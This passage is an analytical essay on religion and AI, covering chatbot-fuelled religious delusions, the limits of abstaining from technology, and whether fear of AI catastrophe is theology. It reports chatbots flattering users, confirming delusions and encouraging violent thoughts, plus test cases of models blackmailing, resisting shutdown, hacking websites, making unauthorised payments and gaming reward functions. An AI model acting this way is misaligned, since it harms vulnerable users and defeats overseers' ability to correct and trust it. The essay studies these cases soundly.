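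Barna produced this research with Gloo, which sells technology to churches and so gains if pastors think they must respond to AI. The survey may also overstate how much people use AI, because it was online and people without the internet could not answer. But that bias is less likely to explain the difference between practising Christians and everyone else, because both groups answered online.

Technology may also affect faith. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI became somewhat less convinced of their religion. If that effect lasts outside the laboratory, heavy users of AI would tend to become less religious, and Zheng's surveys would understate how strongly religious people are drawn to AI in the first place.

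### When a chatbot confirms a revelation

Chatbots have seriously harmed some people in conversations about religious belief. The best-documented cases involve delusions, which are fixed beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and others obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from these logs. One user discussed new discoveries in physics and mathematics with the chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another got the chatbot to write a ritual message to preserve its personality, which the message described as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". He pasted the message into one conversation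 after another, and the chatbot told him that he had built a kind of symbolic consciousness.

Moore's team used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or undue agreement, and in 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so these rates come from conversations that went badly wrong.

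*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of 185 reports from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Relatives, partners and friends wrote about half of them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in about half of these the chatbot had confirmed the beliefs. Religious themes appeared in 18 of the 102 and "technospiritual" or mystical ones in 17, and some reports may have had both. By far the most common theme, in 47, was that the AI was conscious. Many of the people had become isolated or lost relationships, and four had died by suicide.

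The support group invited people to report harm, so these figures don't show how common such cases are. They also give little reason to think that religious people are especially vulnerable, because 16 of the 102 believed they had made a scientific discovery, nearly as many as had religious delusions. Psychiatrists treated religious delusions long before chatbots existed, and people with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their beliefs for more than a century. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) reviews the published cases and leaves open whether chatbots cause psychosis or supply the subject matter for an existing illness.

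The proposed mechanism is agreement. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people rate agreement highly, so a model learns to agree more than it should. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering. Here too, the reward did not match what the developers wanted. This tendency to agree also explains how religious belief can make a person vulnerable. If someone tells a priest that God has chosen her to save the planet, he will probably ask some gentle questions, but a chatbot that has learned to agree may affirm the belief and give her a title. One chatbot told a user that he was "the seer walking inside the cracked machine". A clinical case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a patient who turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience,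 and the chatbot recast his symptoms as a spiritual awakening.

Belonging to a church might still protect people, because members see each other every week and may notice when someone stops sleeping or announces a mission. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who were harmed with similar people who used chatbots as heavily without harm, and ask how often each group had attended services beforehand.

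### A household without screens

Suppose a family follows Kingsnorth's call for refusal and keeps no phones, computers or televisions, and its teenage daughter is lonely. In another house she might spend her evenings with a companion chatbot. She would then be the sort of person who appears in Morrin's reports, where companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot and 13 of the people harmed were under 18. A friend may lend her a phone, but short visits are unlikely to become months of nightly conversation. The family's rule protects her from this harm by limiting her access to chatbots.

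A family's religious abstention from technology does not help a grandfather who has a heart attack just after criminals have locked the hospital's computers. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. It did not involve AI, but AI models that are good at finding flaws in software could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent. The Amish, who keep computers out of their homes, also depend on hospitals, and *Living the Good Life?* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2012) examines their patterns of hospital use.

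An engineered disease would reach the family too. In May 2020, after seven people in a rural Amish community in Ohio had caught COVID-19, health workers tested 30 more residents, and 23 were infected. *COVID-19 Outbreak in an Amish Community* (Ali, Kondapally and colleagues, 2020) linked the rapid spread to social gatherings. People who felt ill may have been the first to ask for a test, so the share infected in the whole community was probably lower. But the visits and shared meals that keep people from being lonely also let the virus spread, and the community was not isolated enough to keep it out.

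| Harm | What the family's abstention does | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Prevents nearly all of it | Rules for schools and for friends' houses |
| A chatbot that confirms a delusion | Prevents the chatbot's part in it | Relatives who notice, and chatbots trained to disagree |
| A scam call in a relative's cloned voice | Prevents it only if there is no telephone either | A password agreed within the family |
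| An attack on the hospital | Nothing | Backups, and staff who can work on paper |
| An engineered disease | Nothing, unless the family also avoids other people | Checks on orders for dangerous DNA, vaccines, clean indoor air |
| An AI system that escapes human control | Nothing | Tests before release, limits on what companies may build |

Abstaining reduces the harms that come from a person's own use of a device, but not those that reach her through other people, institutions or the air. Existential risk from AI is entirely of the second kind, because it threatens people whether or not they use AI. If a family estimated its yearly chance of serious harm from its own use of AI at 1 in 100, and its chance of dying in a general AI disaster at 1 in 1,000, abstaining would remove the first risk and leave the second unchanged.

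The family might reply that if everyone refused, nobody would build the dangerous systems. That is true, but the protection would then come from everyone's refusal, not the family's alone. More than a billion people use AI, while the Amish are about one in 20,000 of the world's people, and companies lose no customers when people who never used AI refuse it. Believers who want to reduce this risk have to affect what other people do, as the church leaders who asked governments to regulate AI tried to do.

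If the electricity grid failed for a year, self-sufficient communities that farm with horses and preserve food would be better placed to survive than almost anyone in a city, and their survival could prevent human extinction. They would still need some luck, because Amish workshops buy propane and drill batteries from the outside world, and hungry neighbours would come looking for food. Self-sufficiency would not protect them from a superintelligence whose goals required land and energy, because it would have a use for their farmland too.

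## Whether belief in AI catastrophe is itself religious

Some critics think people who warn that an AI system could escape human control are retelling an old religious story, with a computer in the place of God or the devil. The four questions put to religious warnings apply to the technical account too. The danger is a capable system with goals nobody chose. Protection comes from alignment, from testing and, if those fail, from refusing to build what nobody can control. If such a system could escape, a family that gives up its phones would be no safer from it. The recommendations range from better tests to a worldwide halt, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The account contains no protective claim, since nobody who relies on it expects a God or spirit to limit the harm. It is much harder to say what would count against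 the account.

### Prophecy, judgement and a saved few

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, popularized the comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found that popular books on robots share three elements with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it. In his later book of the same title, Geraci (2010) concentrated on writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would copy their minds into machines and live forever.

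Geraci was mostly describing a hope, but others have since extended his comparison to the fear of AI catastrophe. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) matches predictions of AI doom with a religious pattern of six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In this account, superintelligence is often the Antichrist, the researcher who solves alignment is the saviour, and the saved few are those who can afford the technology.

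Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, writes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that religious prophets expect some people to be spared if they are faithful, and that AI prophets expect the same if developers align AI with human values. He also suspects that frightening forecasts help to sell the product, and cites a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in various ways. That suspicion is reasonable when the head of an AI company gives the warning, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they want governments to forbid the research.

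Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, thinks futurists pick up religious ideas without noticing, mainly from Western European Protestantism. In *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Farsight, she says that if people define God simply as a being who knows everything and can do everything, an advanced machine easily fits the role. One of her examples is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, which he thought had harmed some readers. The idea is a doctrine of hell in which a computer does the punishing, and no observation could count against it, but the technical account of AI risk does not depend on it. Singler describes herself as methodologically agnostic,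 meaning that she studies such beliefs without ruling on whether they are true.

### What a resemblance can show

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan finds older and stranger religious parallels to AI risk than most critics do. He recalls that some late medieval theologians, anxious not to limit God's freedom, came to imagine a being of sheer power whose conduct nobody could predict. They distinguished how God does act from everything he could do, and Moynihan compares this with the difference between an aligned and an unaligned superintelligence. Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, emphasizes these parallels but denies that they make the risk unreal.

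Moynihan's argument draws on a German dispute about the idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that progress was only a disguised form of the Christian hope for the end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had begun to believe in progress because the end kept failing to arrive. In his view the idea was new, but people expected it to answer questions that religion had once answered, such as what history is for, and it could not. Moynihan thinks the idea of existential risk is open to the same misuse, which he sees in the expectation that an aligned superintelligence would settle every human question for good.

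Moynihan also distinguishes an apocalypse from an extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order, because God judges the dead and rewards the faithful, whereas an extinction leaves a universe with nobody to judge or be judged. If a superintelligence turned the Earth into paperclips, the people who had predicted it would die with everyone else. The technical account therefore lacks the coming judgement and the saved few found in the hopes that Geraci studied.

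Neither an idea's origin nor its resemblance to religious teaching shows whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that supporters of the theory had predicted.

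Thelot nevertheless concludes from the likeness that policymakers don't need to worry as much about the warnings. But a true warning can fit the same six stages, so it can be a mistake to dismiss one because it sounds like prophecy. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that the gases in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The world was careless, scientists found a hole over Antarctica, governments agreed on a treaty, and the layer should recover later this century.

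The poor record of such predictions is better evidence against them than their form is. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world, and Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have little record of producing apocalyptic outcomes. Most entries on the list are religious, so they count mainly against reading dates out of scripture. One reply in *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* is that modern arguments are much more sophisticated. But the biologist Paul Ehrlich also had much more sophisticated arguments when he wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. His example shows that a secular, educated forecaster of disaster can be badly wrong, which is a reason to begin with some doubt about any new one. HumanProgress, a site that collects evidence of improving living standards, compares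 Yudkowsky with Ehrlich and asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if doom has not happened.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) goes through Yudkowsky and Soares's book and concludes that its method is closer to theology than to science. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that the book theorises about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and allows only two outcomes, alignment or extinction. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, and critics had told them that this work would destroy the world. That gave them a motive, but their argument deserves an answer on its merits.

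Barnett and colleagues' central example is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, because developers train it until it says friendly things. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could doubt anybody's friendliness in this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and they argue that we rightly ignore the second possibility without specific evidence of a plot. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

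The blogger S.K. replied paragraph by paragraph in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair point about motive, but it also explains away the missing evidence, as the believer in Flew's parable explains away the gardener's absence. Testers could check the explanation by varying how much opportunity models have to escape. Someone who thinks that models behave well only because they are weak should predict that they will behave worse in realistic simulations where escape seems possible. If they behave no worse, that would count against the explanation.

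The two sides also interpret the same misbehaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a test and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and take them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour. S.K. points to odder behaviour, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, since people with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion headed *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader likewise argued that a superintelligent human would be dangerous simply because other people do not share all of that person's preferences. The argument that human drives are dangerous too preserves the worry about AI, but it weakens the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are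 "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, because a system that has picked up human drives from human writing has a better chance of matching them.

The book's argument that AI would develop strange preferences relies largely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and nobody could have foreseen that this would produce a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a creature learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They compare training to upbringing, saying that a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will condemn it too. But the Medici grew up among Christians who regarded interest as a sin, and they built one of Europe's richest banks partly by concealing interest in currency exchanges. They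 had learnt both the rule and how to get round it, which is roughly what AI researchers fear AI will do. A forum reader adds that developers may be able to alter every connection, but only through a simple scoring rule whose effects they do not understand in detail.

The disagreement that matters most for policy is whether engineers will get a second chance to align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think they must solve alignment while AI is weak, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill us would succeed the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between "before" and "after" AI becomes that powerful. They observe that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them. This method did make language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but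 it works only on problems that people notice. OpenAI took about three months to notice the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, and a more capable system might conceal its actions for longer.

### Yudkowsky's own standard

Yudkowsky is an awkward target for the charge of theology because he made his name by bringing it against others. His August 2007 essay "Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable" retells the biblical story of Elijah as an experiment, in which Elijah and the priests of Baal each lay a bull on an altar and the god who sends down fire is the real one. Yudkowsky argues that ancient believers expected their religion to make a visible difference, and that people came to treat religion as a separate domain, beyond proof or disproof, only after the evidence had gone against it. In "Belief in Belief", another essay from that summer, he borrowed the astronomer Carl Sagan's story of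 a man who says there is a dragon in his garage and, like the believer in Flew's parable, has an excuse for every failure to detect it. Yudkowsky observed that the man must know quite well what an empty garage looks like, because he always knows in advance which result he will have to explain away.

A third essay of his from 2007, "Conservation of Expected Evidence", contains the rule most relevant to the dispute. If seeing something would raise your confidence in a theory, looking for it and not seeing it must lower your confidence. Suppose a theory of bad drives predicts that a model will cheat in 10 per cent of test runs, and the rival theory predicts 2 per cent. One run with cheating makes the first theory five times more likely relative to the second. Each honest run reduces its odds by about 8 per cent, so 19 honest runs cancel one dishonest run. Anyone who counts the cheating must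 also count the honest runs, even though each is much weaker evidence.

Under this rule, Yudkowsky and Soares can call friendly conversation weak evidence, since developers trained the model to be friendly, but they can't say it is no evidence at all. Barnett and colleagues accuse them of claiming, whenever new evidence appears, that their theory had always allowed for it. Answering that charge requires looking at predictions people wrote down before the evidence appeared.

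### Predictions that came before the evidence

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, when no AI system could have done what he described. He argued that a robot built to play chess would, unless its designers took special precautions, resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each of these things would help it win at chess.

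Omohundro's prediction was risky in Popper's sense, and part of it has come true. Models resisted shutdown in Schlatter's tests, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into outside websites to answer a test question, a motive that closely resembles the one Omohundro gave his robot. His prediction about copying has less support so far. METR estimated that agents have little ability to copy themselves, but that doesn't show whether they would try.

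The mirror theory offers another explanation for the successes, since modern models are trained on Omohundro's work and on many stories about computers that resist being shut down. Testers could separate the two explanations by scheduling the shutdown for after the model finishes its task. A model that resists in order to finish its task should then stop resisting, while a model that is imitating those stories might resist anyway.

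The technical account's claim about faulty rewards has a longer record. A reader in the *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* discussion cites a 1998 paper on a simulated bicycle. The learning program was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it circled near the starting point and collected the reward repeatedly. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learnt to drive back and forth along one straight stretch. The reader argued that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting something researchers already knew. That is fair to the researchers, and their earlier work also makes the claim more secure, because people with no stake in arguments about extinction repeatedly found the same problem.

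Other expectations have not held up. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Nothing so abrupt had happened by late 2026, when several companies were still close rivals. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. Both critics and defenders should take these failures into account, but they bear more on how fast the danger would arrive and how early it would show than on whether it exists.

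### Forecasts with dates and how to score them

In discussions in 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, made differing forecasts that anyone could later check. They estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put it below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard.

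Such forecasts are usually marked by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores close to 1, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If we take their limits as their forecasts, Christiano scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky 0.71. Both did much worse than somebody who always answers 50 per cent, though Yudkowsky did somewhat better than Christiano. The result counts against the view that alarmed forecasters always exaggerate what AI will be able to do, but it is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

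In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Unlike most religious prophecies, his forecast has a deadline, November 2029, but it gives no numerical probability. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, without a date.

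The probability a forecaster gives to an AI takeover determines how much we should lower our trust in her if 2029 passes without one. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, one who puts the risk at 50 per cent and one who puts it at 1 per cent. If no takeover happens, our trust in the first should fall from 50 per cent to about 34. Had she said 10 per cent, it should fall only to about 48. Survival would therefore discredit somebody who had been nearly certain of disaster, but it would count only slightly against somebody who had put the risk at one in ten, even though that risk would be reason enough for drastic action.

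Forecasters can get round this by answering many smaller questions. The events, probabilities and outcomes in this table are invented.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model released that year resists a shutdown it was told to allow, in at least one run in ten | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| A company withdraws a model after finding that it had hidden a goal | 50% | 20% | Yes |
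| An agent keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running for a week | 40% | 5% | No |
| An agent acting against instructions causes at least 100 deaths | 20% | 2% | No |

The worried forecaster did better here, with an average Brier score of about 0.14 against the sceptic's 0.28. If none of the four events had happened, the sceptic would have done much better, with 0.03 against 0.24. Four questions are too few to judge anybody, but forty might be enough to show whose picture of AI was more accurate. Barnett and colleagues could take part too, since their belief that developers will keep fixing problems in time implies low probabilities in every row.

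Betting also forces people to be exact, but an ordinary bet on the end of the world is useless to the pessimist, who could never spend the winnings. Two readers in the forum discussion tried to solve this with a loan. The sceptic would give the pessimist $1,000 in 2026, and the pessimist would repay about twice as much in 2035, adjusted for interest, if the world still existed. They haggled over the rate, mostly because the sceptic could have invested the money and might never get it back. Someone who gives disaster a 50 per cent chance by 2035 expects to repay half the agreed sum on average, so a pessimist who refuses every such loan may believe less than he says.

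### The step with no earlier case

No scoring method can test the last step of the technical account, from a misbehaving system to human extinction, because nothing like it has happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be proved wrong if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. But its claim is conditional, so no number of years without catastrophe counts against it until somebody builds one. HumanProgress overlooks this when it demands a date. The decisive experiment would be to build a superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

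Scientists have assessed the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe before without relying on theology. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everyone. They had no earlier case either, but they had measured how nuclei behave, so they could calculate that the reaction would lose heat too fast to spread. Such calculations could still go wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would do nothing.

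Physicists could calculate that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has comparable equations for the goals of an AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot show with the same rigour that a superintelligence would kill everyone, nor can Barnett and colleagues show that repeated fixing will keep working. Near certainty in either direction goes beyond the evidence. The charge that belief in AI catastrophe is theology is strongest against the people who are nearly certain of it, and largely doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent.

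### Findings that should lower confidence

People who accept the technical account should say in advance what would make them accept it less. These findings would:

1. More capable models resist shutdown less often than weaker ones, without special instructions, in tests that they do not recognise as tests.
2. Agents misbehave no more often as their opportunities grow, for example when a simulation gives them a realistic chance to escape.
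3. Researchers correctly predict what a new model will want in unfamiliar situations from its training data alone. This would contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict".
4. Researchers reliably find goals that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model.
5. Systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work operate for years, with wide access to money and machinery, and make no serious attempt to take control.

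There is already some evidence on the fourth. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers, which led it, among other things, to add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data. The teams knew there was something to find, and the model was far weaker than a superintelligence, so the result should lower confidence in the account only a little. Confidence should fall much further if teams kept succeeding with stronger models, including some in which nobody had hidden anything.
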